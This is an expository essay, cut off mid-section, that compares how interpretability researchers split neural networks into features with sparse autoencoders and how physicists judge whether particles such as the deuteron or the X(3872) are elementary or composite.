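# Are the Parts of a Neural Network Discovered or Chosen? Learned Features Compared with Elementary Particles

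## What interpretability counts as a part of a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains what a neural network does by examining its internal computation. Researchers usually start with decomposition, in which they describe the network as a combination of simpler parts, study each part alone, and then explain the whole through the parts and their connections. The network may already have had these parts, or the researchers' method may have supplied them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) considers both possibilities. Models may be in some fundamental sense composed of the units that researchers call features, or features may be "just a convenient post-hoc description". The paper leans towards the first view because similar features appeared in different models, but it does not firmly commit to it.

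Physicists face an older version of this problem, because whether a particle counts as elementary depends largely on the theory that describes it. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) compared its programme of interpretability research to the discovery of cells, DNA and subatomic particles, and proposed, as a deliberately speculative claim, that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks.

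### Activations, weights and layers

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using coefficients called weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The lists of numbers, called activations, differ from input to input. An activation of *n* numbers is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in *n*-dimensional space.

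Researchers can read every weight and record every activation in a trained network. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, observed in 2023 that people know the arithmetic of such a network exactly but do not know why it produces the behaviour it does. The dispute about parts is therefore about which groupings of these numbers should count as units, not about missing data.

Most current language models are transformers, whose structure Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in a survey of the field. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream. At every layer, two components read the stream *h* and add something to it:

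h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention module, Attn, moves information between tokens. The multi-layer perceptron, MLP, works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero), and compresses the result. Since every component only adds to the stream, the stream at any layer equals the input plus all the outputs so far. The architecture therefore provides one decomposition without further analysis, but its terms are whole components, each of which does many jobs.

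### Neurons and attention heads

A neuron is one position in the list of numbers that makes up a layer's activation. Engineers build networks out of neurons, so neurons were the obvious first candidates for the parts, and many neurons in vision models responded to something recognisable. In the image classifier InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to curves of a particular orientation. They gave seven lines of evidence for this interpretation. For example, when they optimised images to make one of these neurons fire, the images showed curves. When they rotated a curve, one neuron stopped firing as the neuron for the next orientation started. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

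The same network contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Olah and colleagues looked for a subtle property common to cats and cars, but found that the neuron responds separately to whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. In a small language model, Bricken and colleagues described a neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons also make connections harder to explain. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

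Attention heads were the other early candidate. A head is one of several units that run in parallel inside an attention module. For each token, it computes how much weight to give the other tokens and writes a mixture of information from them into the residual stream. Some heads have recognisable functions. For instance, two heads can work together to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) reports that researchers initially hoped to use neurons and heads as the basic units, but polysemanticity made them unsuitable.

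### Directions and superposition

A direction in activation space is a fixed weighted combination of neurons. A single neuron is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero. The idea that directions carry meaning comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) generalised this idea by describing the whole activation as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

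In parts of a transformer, researchers have to look for directions rather than individual coordinates. Inside an MLP, ReLU acts on each number separately, so the neurons form what researchers call a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such basis. One can rotate everything that enters the stream and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it. This changes the coordinates but not the network's outputs, so the choice of coordinates is arbitrary.

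According to the superposition hypothesis, unrelated features share neurons because a network stores more features than it has dimensions, using nearly perpendicular directions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Features stored this way interfere with each other, so a reading along one direction also picks up a little of the others. When features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, interference is rare and a nonlinear step can remove much of it.

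Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Three feature directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. If only one feature is present, with strength *t*, the readings along the three directions are *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the feature is recovered exactly, even though three features share two dimensions. If all three features are present with equal strength, their contributions cancel and the activation is zero, as it is when none are present, so no decoder can tell these two inputs apart.

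Networks can learn such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposed pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues stressed that superposition in this setting is the "ground truth" of the model and not just a useful reading of it. They could claim this because they had generated the features themselves and so had a full list of them, which nobody has for a language model.

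Polysemantic neurons are also weaker evidence for superposition than they first appear. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that each lie along one neuron. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so nothing is in superposition. Bricken and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the training objective. Their example has one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Barez and colleagues accordingly still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and note that the methods built on it can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition.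 They also list representations that single directions describe badly, so treating an activation as a sum of directions is an approximation that works only in some cases.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions and outnumber the dimensions, then finding them is a case of dictionary learning, a problem that neuroscientists and signal-processing engineers studied decades earlier. Given many vectors, the task is to find a long list of directions such that each vector is approximately a sum of a few of them. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most common tool for this. It is a small separate network, which researchers train on the activations of the model under study. Written with an encoder matrix *E*, a decoder matrix *D* and constant offsets *b* and *c*, it consists of two steps and a loss:

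f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The encoder turns an activation *x* of *n* numbers into a list *f* of *m* numbers, called latents, where *m* is usually larger than *n*. The function σ keeps the latents from going negative and sets most of them to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as x̂ by adding up the columns of *D*, called the dictionary, weighted by the values in *f*. In the loss, the reconstruction term penalises the difference between *x* and x̂, and the sparsity term, weighted by λ, penalises the use of many latents. A common choice for *S* is the sum of the latents' values. Researchers usually fix the length of each column at one, since otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the columns, without becoming any sparser.

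A toy example illustrates the two terms. Take an activation of two numbers, x = (2.2, 1.6), zero offsets, and a dictionary of three directions: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the encoder returns strengths of 1, 0 and 2. The decoder then computes 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6), which reconstructs x exactly from two latents. If the first latent is generally active on French text and the third on recipes, an analyst will interpret this activation as a recipe in French.

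But 2.2 × d₁ + 1.6 × d₂ also rebuilds the activation perfectly, so only the sparsity term separates the two accounts. The strengths add up to 3 in the first account and 3.8 in this one, so with λ = 0.1 the losses are 0.30 and 0.38. Suppose the analyst now adds one direction to the dictionary, d₄ = (0.81, 0.59), which points along the activation itself. A single latent of strength 2.72 then rebuilds the activation, up to rounding, at a loss of 0.27. On this input, a "French recipe" latent has replaced the "French" and "recipe" latents, although the network has not changed.

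An analyst who trains an SAE has to settle at least five things beforehand:

- The dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues decomposed one layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries that ranged from 512 to 131,072 directions. Anthropic called the size a "knob" for varying the resolution of the view, and Leask and colleagues call the choice subjective.
- The degree of sparsity. A higher λ yields fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.
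- The activation function σ. ReLU combined with a penalty on strengths tends to understate how strongly a latent is present. Gated SAEs avoid this by computing separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent. Top-k SAEs keep the *k* largest latents and set the others to zero, so that *k* takes over the role of λ.
- The layer, and the place within it: the residual stream, the MLP output or the attention output. Barez and colleagues report dictionaries of two to four times the width of the stream in early layers and eight to sixteen times in late ones.
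- The training data. If two features always occur together in the data, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, no method that relies on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

The amount of data matters too, though the usual scores may not show how. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports experiments on three language models and four SAE designs. As the data grew, the one-to-one reproducibility of the SAEs' latents kept improving substantially, while measures of how well the SAEs function followed a different pattern. The analyst's method of selecting data also changed the result. Random samples better preserved reconstruction, whereas samples chosen for diversity often produced latents that were easier to describe in words.

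Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure to guide such decisions but found none that satisfied them. They settled on several criteria instead: people should be able to interpret when a latent is active and what it does downstream, and the latents together should account for much of what the layer does.

### Circuits

Researchers need more than a list of latents to explain a computation, so they look for circuits, which are sets of connected internal parts that carry out one task. *Zoom In* defined a circuit as a group of features and the weights that connect them, such as wheel and window detectors and the weights connecting them to a car detector. Barez and colleagues define a circuit more generally as a subgraph of the model's computation, with parts as nodes and flows of information as edges.

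The definition doesn't specify what the nodes are. Some researchers look for the smallest set of heads and MLP layers that reproduces a capability across a dataset of prompts. Others trace how individual latents lead to the answer on a single prompt. The first kind of circuit may contain a whole MLP layer as one node, where the second would show many latents. The nodes in a circuit therefore depend on what the analyst has already chosen to count as a part.

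### Two meanings of "feature"

Much confusion in this literature comes from two uses of the word "feature". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates them with a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The *vehicle* of a representation is the thing inside the system that carries information, such as a neuron or a direction. Its *content* is what the vehicle represents, such as a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. "This text is in French" is a feature in the content sense. A latent is at most a vehicle, and it may carry no clear content.

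The distinction splits the question about parts in two. Whether a model represents the language of a text is a question about content, and researchers may agree on the answer while they disagree about whether the vehicle is one direction, several, or a curved surface. Even on the side of the vehicle there is no agreed usage. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the causal evidence that interpretability claims require, count four objects that go by the name of feature:

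- individual neurons;
- linear directions that vary with some property of interest;
- elements of an SAE's dictionary, now the dominant use;
- nodes in a circuit.

Joshi and colleagues use "feature" for any subspace of the representation, and leave it to further evidence whether that subspace is meaningful. For Barez and colleagues, a geometric structure in activation space counts as a feature of a concept only if its activation both predicts the concept and has a causal effect on the concept's expression. A direction found by an SAE can therefore meet the first definition but not the second. Causal representation learning, a neighbouring field, starts from the stronger premise that true underlying factors generated the data, and it aims to recover them. Most interpretability work does not explicitly assume this, though talk of "the" features of a model often suggests it.

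### Canonical units and dependence on the analyst

Leask and colleagues propose three tests for whether a set of parts belongs to the network and not to the method, and call units that pass all three canonical. The units must be unique, so that no other set would do as well; complete, so that nothing the network represents is missing; and indivisible ("atomic" in their terms), so that none breaks down into smaller units. In the toy example, the "French recipe" latent is divisible if "French" and "recipe" are units in their own right. A dictionary with no latent for Korean is incomplete if the model represents Korean. Leask and colleagues doubt, based on their own experiments, that SAEs find canonical units, and Williams and colleagues question whether one should expect a single correct decomposition at all.

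A decomposition that fails these tests depends on the analyst in some way, and different kinds of dependence have different consequences.

What counts as a part of a model may depend on the analyst's concepts, because researchers find what they have names and tests for. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Similarly, if sentiment changes only when the topic does in an analyst's texts, the analyst cannot separate the two inside the model. This dependence limits what people discover but doesn't make the discovery less real, since the filing was magnetic before anyone tested it.

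What counts as a part may depend on the level of detail. A small dictionary may have one latent where a large one has several. Both descriptions can be accurate, like a road map and a street plan of the same city, provided that someone can say how the latents in one relate to those in the other. An analyst who accepts both gives up the claim that one level of detail is the right one.

A division into parts may also rest on an arbitrary choice among equally good descriptions. Joshi and colleagues show how easily this happens when reconstruction is the only standard. An analyst can scramble any autoencoder's internal code with an invertible transformation and build the reverse transformation into the decoder. The output and the reconstruction error stay the same for every input, but a latent that stood for speech may now stand for a blend of speech and music. The evidence does not favour the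 original labels over the blended ones, so in this case the analyst has supplied the parts. A sparsity penalty rules out many such scramblings, because most of them turn a code with few active latents into one with many, but several sparse solutions can still reach similar values of the loss.

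## How physicists decide which particles are elementary

Physicists first tried to determine which particles are elementary by experiment alone, and later came to rely on theories. The theoretical physicist Steven Weinberg (1997) reviewed this history in *What Is An Elementary Particle?* and admitted that no one really knows what an elementary particle is. He had no trouble defining "particle" itself as a physical system whose only continuously variable property is its total momentum. An electron qualifies because it is completely described by its momentum and its spin around some axis, and quantum mechanics allows spin only certain separate values. A hydrogen atom in its lowest energy state is also a particle, since one momentum describes the motion of the whole atom, but a free electron and a free proton together are not, because describing them takes two momenta.

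A particle can have parts. Everyone agrees that the hydrogen atom is not elementary, but it is harder to say what "elementary" means or to apply the term to less familiar cases.

### Knocking particles apart

Early in the twentieth century, physicists tested whether a particle was elementary by trying to knock or pull something out of it. J. J. Thomson used an electric field to pull electrons out of atoms, so atoms were not elementary. Electrons seemed to be elementary because nobody could get anything out of them.

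This way of thinking misled physicists about the atomic nucleus. Some radioactive nuclei emit electrons, so physicists concluded that nuclei consist of protons and electrons. When James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, most of them assumed that it was a proton and an electron bound together. But molecular spectra had already shown that the nitrogen-14 nucleus is a boson. If it consisted of 14 protons and 7 electrons, as the old model held, it would be a fermion, because it would contain an odd number of such particles. Chadwick mentioned the problem but still thought that an elementary neutron had little to recommend it. Opinion changed after 1936, when Merle Tuve and colleagues found that nuclear forces treat protons and neutrons alike, so that if one was elementary, the other had to be too. The electron that leaves a radioactive nucleus is created in the decay, so it was not part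 of the nucleus beforehand.

Accelerators then made the test useless for a whole class of particles. In a collision, energy can turn into new particles. Protons and antiprotons come out when mesons collide, and mesons come out when protons collide, so by the old test each would be a part of the other. By the late 1950s there were also far more kinds of particle than theorists wanted to call elementary, but it was hard to check which were composite. Enrico Fermi and Chen-Ning Yang had proposed that the pion, a light meson, is a nucleon (a proton or neutron) bound to an antinucleon. In hydrogen, the binding energy is about one part in seventy million of the atom's mass. In Fermi and Yang's pion, it would have to cancel almost all the mass of the constituents, and nobody could tell from the outside that such a particle had parts.

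Geoffrey Chew and others turned this difficulty into a principle, which they called nuclear democracy. Under this principle, any particle may count as a bound state of any others whose conserved labels, such as electric charge, add up to its own. The idea was respectable at the time. Veneziano (1969), in *Elementary particles*, described two promising approaches to the strong force and took them to suggest that supposedly elementary particles might all be bound states of each other. In a 1975 talk, Werner Heisenberg said that a proton could equally well consist of a neutron and a pion, or of a Lambda hyperon and a kaon, and that the difference between elementary and composite particles had "basically disappeared". Heisenberg (1976), in *The nature of elementary particles*, reasoned that it may be meaningless to ask what a particle's constituents are, because high-energy collisions do not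 conserve the number of particles. He thought that experiments had already answered the question and that theory could not add much.

Weinberg called Heisenberg's conclusion "rather exaggerated". The experiments had shown that the knock-out test fails, but long before 1975 many physicists had adopted a definition that does not depend on it.

### Fields in the Lagrangian

In quantum field theory, the basic ingredients of nature are fields, and a particle is a bundle of energy in a field. A photon, for example, is a bundle of energy in the electromagnetic field. Theorists usually write such a theory as a Lagrangian, an expression that lists the fields and their interactions. A particle is elementary if its field appears in the Lagrangian, and composite if it does not. Its mass and stability are irrelevant. The muon is elementary even though it decays in about two millionths of a second, while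 the proton, which nobody has seen decay, is composite.

The criterion is useless to anyone who doesn't know the Lagrangian, and for the strong force nobody did until the 1970s, when physicists accepted the theory now called the Standard Model. Its elementary particles are:

- six kinds of quark, each in three varieties called colours;
- six leptons, namely the electron, the muon, the tau and three neutrinos;
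- twelve gauge bosons, which carry forces: the photon, the W⁺, W⁻ and Z⁰, and eight gluons;
- the Higgs boson, which experiments at the Large Hadron Collider found in 2012.

When Weinberg wrote, the Higgs boson had not yet been found. The W and Z particles have mass, so each has one more spin state than a massless particle would. In the original Standard Model these extra states come from an elementary field, whereas in rival "technicolor" theories they are composite. Weinberg wrote that deciding between these theories was, in a sense, the main reason for building the collider.

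On this list, protons, neutrons and the hundreds of mesons discovered since the Second World War are all composites of quarks and gluons. Yet physicists believe that no one can ever knock a quark out of a proton and isolate it. Weinberg calls the proton composite because the theory's Lagrangian has fields for quarks and gluons but none for protons. Experiments also contributed. CERN's *CMS looks deep inside quarks* dates the evidence that protons consist of quarks to 1968, when electrons scattered off protons as if from small objects inside. But interpreting a scattering pattern as evidence for parts requires a theory of how parts would scatter electrons.

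Some physicists would not base the list of elementary particles on fields. For *What Is a Particle?*, Quanta Magazine asked a dozen particle physicists that question and received very different answers, including "a quantum excitation of a field" and a mathematical representation of the symmetries of space and time. Nima Arkani-Hamed, who computes collision outcomes without fields, called them "a convenient fiction" because detectors register only particles. He regards the Lagrangian as one way to organise the calculations and a poor basis for a list of what exists.

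### A test on the deuteron

Before the Standard Model, theorists looked for a way to tell elementary from composite particles without knowing the Lagrangian. A theorem by the mathematician Norman Levinson seemed to offer one, because it relates the numbers of stable composite particles and unstable elementary ones to how scattering changes as the energy rises from zero to infinity. But the theorem belongs to non-relativistic quantum mechanics, which fails at high energies. According to *Generalization of Weinberg's Compositeness Relations* (2021), physicists had thought it impossible to use low-energy scattering to tell whether a particle is elementary, until Weinberg did so in one case.

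His 1965 paper examined the deuteron, the nucleus of heavy hydrogen, which consists of a proton and a neutron with a binding energy *B* of only 2.22 million electronvolts (MeV). Physicists already assumed that the deuteron was composite, but the paper gave a new demonstration based on the measured scattering of slow neutrons and protons, with no specific assumption about the forces between them.

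Suppose that nature does contain an elementary deuteron, and that the deuteron in the laboratory is a quantum mixture:

|deuteron⟩ = √Z |elementary deuteron⟩ + √(1 − Z) |neutron and proton⟩

*Z* is the probability of finding the elementary deuteron in the physical one. If *Z* = 0 the deuteron is entirely composite. Kinugawa and Hyodo (2024), in *Compositeness of hadrons, nuclei, and atomic systems*, explain how scattering can reveal this number. The probability of finding a neutron and a proton is a sum over all the energies *E* that the pair might have:

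1 − Z = Σ |V(E)|² / (E + B)²

Here *V*(*E*) is the strength with which the interaction connects the deuteron to a pair of energy *E*. When *B* is small, the denominator is very small for slow pairs, so they dominate the sum. The contribution from fast pairs depends on short-distance details of the force that nobody knows exactly, but it is small. The sum then depends only on *B* and the strength of the coupling between the deuteron and a slow pair. The more composite the deuteron is, the larger this coupling must be. Experimenters can measure the coupling because it also affects how slow neutrons bounce off protons.

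Two lengths describe slow scattering. The scattering length *a* gives its strength at zero energy, and the effective range *r* gives the first correction as the energy rises. They enter the scattering amplitude *f* of a pair with momentum *p* (in units where ħ = 1) as

f(p) = 1 / (−1/a + rp²/2 − ip)

Weinberg's result links both lengths to *Z*:

a = 2R(1 − Z)/(2 − Z)

r = −RZ/(1 − Z)

The length *R* = ħ/√(2μB), where μ is about half the mass of a nucleon, is 4.3 femtometres (fm, 10⁻¹⁵ metres), roughly the size of the deuteron's wave function. Both formulas are accurate to within about the range of the nuclear force, roughly 1.4 fm. One can use the measured values in *A New Look at the X Compositeness from its Lineshape* (Carducci, Cianti and colleagues, 2026).

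| | *a* (fm) | *r* (fm) |
|---|---|---|
| *Z* = 0 | 4.3 | 0 |
| *Z* = 0.2 | 3.8 | −1.1 |
| *Z* = 0.5 | 2.9 | −4.3 |
| *Z* = 0.9 | 0.8 | −39 |
| Measured | 5.42 | 1.73 |

With *Z* = 0, the predictions differ from the measurements by 1.1 and 1.7 fm, which the neglected corrections could roughly explain. With *Z* = 0.2, the differences are 1.6 fm and, for *r*, 2.8 fm, which is twice the range of the force. With *Z* = 0.5, the error in *r* is 6 fm. The sign of *r* is the best clue, because any elementary share makes the predicted *r* negative and the measured value is positive. Weinberg concluded that the deuteron spends most of its time as a composite particle.

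The formulas can show that the deuteron is mostly composite, but they can't give the exact share. Solving for the composite share, 1 − *Z*, from the measured scattering length without the corrections gives 1.68, which is impossible for a probability. Kinugawa and Hyodo review later analyses that account for the range of the force. One puts the composite share between 0.74 and 1, and another puts it between 0.96 and 1. The data therefore rule out a mainly elementary deuteron, but the wider range still allows an elementary share of a quarter.

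### Why deep binding defeats the test

As the binding gets deeper, *R* shrinks while the corrections stay about the same size. Fermi and Yang's pion would have a binding energy of about 1,740 MeV, and the formula then gives an *R* of 0.15 fm. The corrections would be about ten times as large as the terms that contain *Z*, and non-relativistic mechanics would no longer apply anyway. Weinberg said that such arguments cannot be extended to the deeply bound states of particle physics.

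The definition of *Z* also depends on how a theorist divides the Hamiltonian, the operator for the total energy, into a free part and an interaction. The "elementary deuteron" is a state of the free part. Kinugawa and Hyodo point out that this division is not unique. A theorist can choose a free part with no elementary deuteron and adjust the interaction so that every prediction stays the same. *Z* then changes although nothing measurable has changed. *On the nature of near-threshold bound and virtual states* (2020) makes the same point about the field-theory version of *Z*, part of which depends on the theorist's conventions. When binding is weak, a part that does not depend on them becomes so large that the rest hardly matters. This requires that the pair have no orbital angular momentum and that no further coincidence of energies spoil the approximation. Kinugawa and Hyodo consider such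 a coincidence very unlikely but cannot exclude it.

They also object to calling *Z* "elementarity", because it covers everything in the particle except the nearest pair, including heavier pairs, which are also composite. So a *Z* well above zero would not prove that the particle has no parts.

### Molecules of hadrons

Physicists made little use of the deuteron test for decades, but they returned to it after the discovery of exotic hadrons. Hadrons are particles made of quarks and gluons. Ordinary ones fit one of two patterns, a quark with an antiquark or three quarks. The X(3872), discovered in 2003, fits neither pattern well. Its mass is almost exactly the sum of the masses of two mesons, the D⁰ and the anti-D\*⁰. It may be a loosely bound "molecule" of these mesons, much like the deuteron, or a compact cluster of quarks. In this debate, "elementary" only means compact, since nobody doubts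 that the X(3872) contains quarks.

Kinugawa and Hyodo collect estimates of *Z* that vary widely, including one between 0.05 and 0.14 and another between 0.28 and 0.44. They conclude that the X(3872) is mainly a molecule with a small compact core. *Composite nature of exotic states from data analysis* (2025) found that the older data allowed a composite share anywhere from 0 to 1, though newer measurements were compatible with a molecule.

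Carducci and colleagues argue that the best-known result is circular. The LHCb collaboration at CERN fitted the shape of the X(3872) signal with a formula derived from a Lagrangian in which the X has its own field, alongside the two mesons. The fit gives an effective range of −5.34 fm, which by Weinberg's criterion points to an elementary component. But the formula yields a negative effective range whatever the data are, so the fit assumes what it is meant to test. As a check, they fitted neutron–proton scattering with both kinds of formula. The formula for a composite deuteron worked well, but the fit with an elementary deuteron never settled on stable values. They propose that experimenters fit the X(3872) data with the composite formula, which nobody had yet done.

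Even a reliable negative value would not show whether the X(3872) is a molecule. Hanhart (2026), in *Hadronic Molecules*, notes that a positive effective range is a clear sign of a pure molecule, but that a negative one can also arise when a second pair of hadrons has nearly the same mass. For the X(3872), the charged versions of the same mesons form such a pair, and by Carducci and colleagues' formula they lower the effective range by about 1.6 fm. Hanhart prefers to compare what the rival models predict. If the X(3872) is a molecule, and if its couplings respect the known symmetries as closely as those of other hadrons do, there must be another state close to the combined mass of the charged pair. The compact model predicts this partner at a different mass, so an experiment could decide between the two models by searching for it, without measuring *Z*.

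The tetraquark T_cc, which contains two charm quarks, raises the same problem, and there is less data on it. Estimates of its *Z* in Kinugawa and Hyodo's review range from 0.07 to 0.46. *Near-Threshold Dynamics of χc1(3872) and T+cc(3875) States via Effective Range Expansion* (2026) calls both particles predominantly molecular, but it is weak evidence about the compact share because it sets the total molecular share in advance, at 1, 0.8 or 0.5, and then works out which pair of mesons supplies most of it. *Short-range dynamics of X(3872) and Tcc(3875)+ in a coupled-channel framework* (2026) finds that whether T_cc needs a compact component depends on the short-distance dynamics, which low-energy data do not determine.

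### Looking for structure inside quarks and leptons

DESY's *The inner lives of quarks* describes how experimenters test the particles the Standard Model lists as elementary, using a method descended from Ernest Rutherford's. Rutherford fired helium nuclei at gold foil and inferred from their scattering angles that the atom has a small nucleus. At the Large Hadron Collider, quarks inside colliding protons scatter off each other, and each produces a jet of particles whose direction the detectors record.

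If quarks had constituents, these would interact at some high energy scale Λ. At collision energies well below Λ, the effect would look like an extra force that acts only when two quarks meet at a point, with a strength proportional to 1/Λ². Physicists call this a contact interaction. It would send more jets at wide angles to the beam than the known strong force does. By measuring jet angles, physicists can therefore detect signs of a Λ above the collision energy.

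The CMS Collaboration, which runs one of the collider's two general-purpose detectors, reported its latest search in *Measurement of dijet angular distributions and search for beyond the standard model* (2026). The protons collided at 13 trillion electronvolts (TeV), and the most energetic pair of jets had a combined mass of 8.3 TeV. The angular distributions generally agreed with the Standard Model but differed slightly in shape in some mass ranges. In a benchmark model where only left-handed quarks take part, the results exclude contact interactions up to a Λ of 17 TeV if the new force partly cancels the known one, and 37 TeV if it reinforces it. According to CERN, the search's reach corresponds to a distance of about 10⁻²⁰ metres.

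*Searches for Quark and Lepton Compositeness* (2024) explains that if leptons share constituents with quarks, two quarks and two leptons would have a contact interaction, which experimenters can look for in a similar way. CMS has also searched for the effects of heavy new bosons that some kinds of compositeness would involve. It found that a quantity called Y, which is exactly zero in the Standard Model, is within 0.0004 of zero.

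In 1997 Weinberg could say only that if quarks and leptons have parts, the energies involved in binding them must be above several TeV. The limit for quarks is now considerably higher, but no search of this kind can show that a quark has no parts, because the parts could always be bound at a higher energy than the search can reach.

### Effective theories

Since the late 1970s, physicists have also had a reason to doubt that the Lagrangian criterion gives a single list of elementary particles. A theory that is accurate over a limited range of energies and leaves out finer detail is called an effective theory. The Standard Model has fields for quarks but none for pions or nucleons. Physicists can nevertheless correctly calculate how slow pions and nucleons behave using a Lagrangian that has fields for both and none for quarks. In this theory, pions and nucleons are elementary, and atomic nuclei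 are composite. The proton, which is a nucleon, is therefore elementary in this theory but composite in the Standard Model, and each theory is accurate within its range.

Weinberg concluded in the end that physicists can say only that quarks and gluons are *more elementary* than pions and nucleons, because the Standard Model works over a much wider range of energies. Experiments can support this ranking, and it does not depend on convention, because the theory of pions and nucleons breaks down at energies where the Standard Model still gives correct predictions. But physicists do not know where the ranking ends. Weinberg thought that the Standard Model is itself probably an effective theory, and that the theory underlying it may contain no quarks or leptons and perhaps no particles at all. If the basic objects are strings, he added, it may be impossible to call one kind of string truly elementary,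 because theories with different strings are often equivalent.

Even within a single range of energies, physicists have some freedom over which fields to use. In *Weinberg's Compositeness*, van Kolck (2022) notes that adding a field for the deuteron to a theory of nucleons need not change the predictions. Carducci and colleagues add such a field in their composite model, but only as a calculational aid. It never represents a particle that enters or leaves a collision. Whether a particle counts as elementary therefore depends not just on whether it has a field in the Lagrangian, but also on what the theorist says the field is for.

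Physicists are free to choose a theory's fields, but some choices make the theory much more complicated. Van Kolck considers a theory of two particles with a weakly bound state. When *Z* is near 0, leaving out a separate field for the bound state makes little difference. When *Z* is near 1, leaving it out means the theory needs infinitely many interactions with precisely matched strengths, which that single field would replace. He takes this to be the best reason for calling the particle elementary, and quotes Weinberg's advice that physicists may use any degrees of freedom they like but will be sorry if they use the wrong ones. *Z* is measurable in van Kolck's theory but not necessarily in others, and someone who studies a new hadron first has to decide which effective theory applies.

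### What measurements leave open

Peterken (2023), in *The Ontology of Compositeness Within Quantum Field Theory*, concludes from this freedom that field theory has no exact notion of a composite particle. Electrons, pions and atoms all appear in the theory's scattering amplitudes as poles, points where the amplitude becomes infinite. A pole's position gives the particle's mass and lifetime, and its residue gives the strength of the particle's couplings. These numbers don't identify one particle as a part of another. Peterken accepts that an electron and a chair are therefore equally fundamental. He responds to Weinberg's *Z* with the example of positronium, an electron bound to its antiparticle, the positron. A theorist who includes positronium among the free particles gets *Z* = 1 automatically.

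He does keep an approximate notion of parts. The binding energy of a screwed-together chair is a couple of joules, while its mass is equivalent to about 10¹⁸ joules, so the chair behaves almost exactly like its separate pieces. But he thinks that calling quarks parts of a pion is little more than a way to classify the pion. This goes further than his argument supports. He shows that a list of poles is not enough to rank particles as more or less elementary, but physicists also know at which energies a theory with pion fields stops working and one with quark fields still works, which is all that Weinberg's "more elementary" requires.

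Experiments can determine a particle's mass, its binding energy relative to a given pair of particles, its scattering at low energy, and the energies at which a theory fails. For a weakly bound particle such as the deuteron, they also come close to determining how much of it is composite. They do not determine which fields a theorist uses or how the theorist divides the Hamiltonian, because both can change without affecting any measured quantity, much as an analyst can scramble an autoencoder's code without affecting the reconstruction. For a deeply bound particle, "composite" has a definite meaning only after the theorist has made those choices.

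## Pairs of exact theories that disagree about what is elementary

Weinberg could call quarks more elementary than pions because the Standard Model still works at energies where the theory of pions and nucleons fails. But physicists also know pairs of theories, related by what is called a duality, that start from different elementary particles but make the same predictions at every energy, so Weinberg's ranking does not apply to them.

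*Dualities in Physics* (De Haro and Cinti, 2026) defines a duality as an isomorphism, here a one-to-one translation of the states and quantities of one theory into those of another. The translation must preserve the value of every quantity. It must also give the same result whether a state is translated before or after it evolves over time.

### Position and momentum

Quantum mechanics offers a simple example. A physicist can describe a particle on a line by a wave function ψ(x), whose squared magnitude gives the probability of finding the particle near position *x*. The Fourier transform turns it into a function of momentum *p*:

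ψ̃(p) = (1/√(2πħ)) ∫ e^(−ipx/ħ) ψ(x) dx

A similar integral turns ψ̃ back into ψ, so no information is lost. A state that looks simple in one description can look complicated in the other. If ψ is a narrow peak of width Δx, then ψ̃ has a spread of at least ħ/(2Δx), so a well-localised particle combines a wide range of momenta. Both descriptions still give the same result for every average and every probability.

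In 1932, John von Neumann made explicit what the position and momentum descriptions share. In his formulation, a state is a vector in an abstract space, and the two descriptions use different axes for that space. The choice of axes is as arbitrary as the choice of coordinates for a transformer's residual stream. De Haro and Cinti call what the two descriptions share their common core.

### The sine-Gordon and Thirring models

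The sine-Gordon model and the massive Thirring model differ in what is elementary, unlike position and momentum descriptions, which contain the same particle. Both models are field theories with one dimension of space and one of time. *LonTI Lectures on Sine-Gordon and Thirring* (Torrielli, 2022) explains the relation between them in detail.

The sine-Gordon model has a single field φ, with the potential energy

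V(φ) = (m²/β²)(1 − cos βφ)

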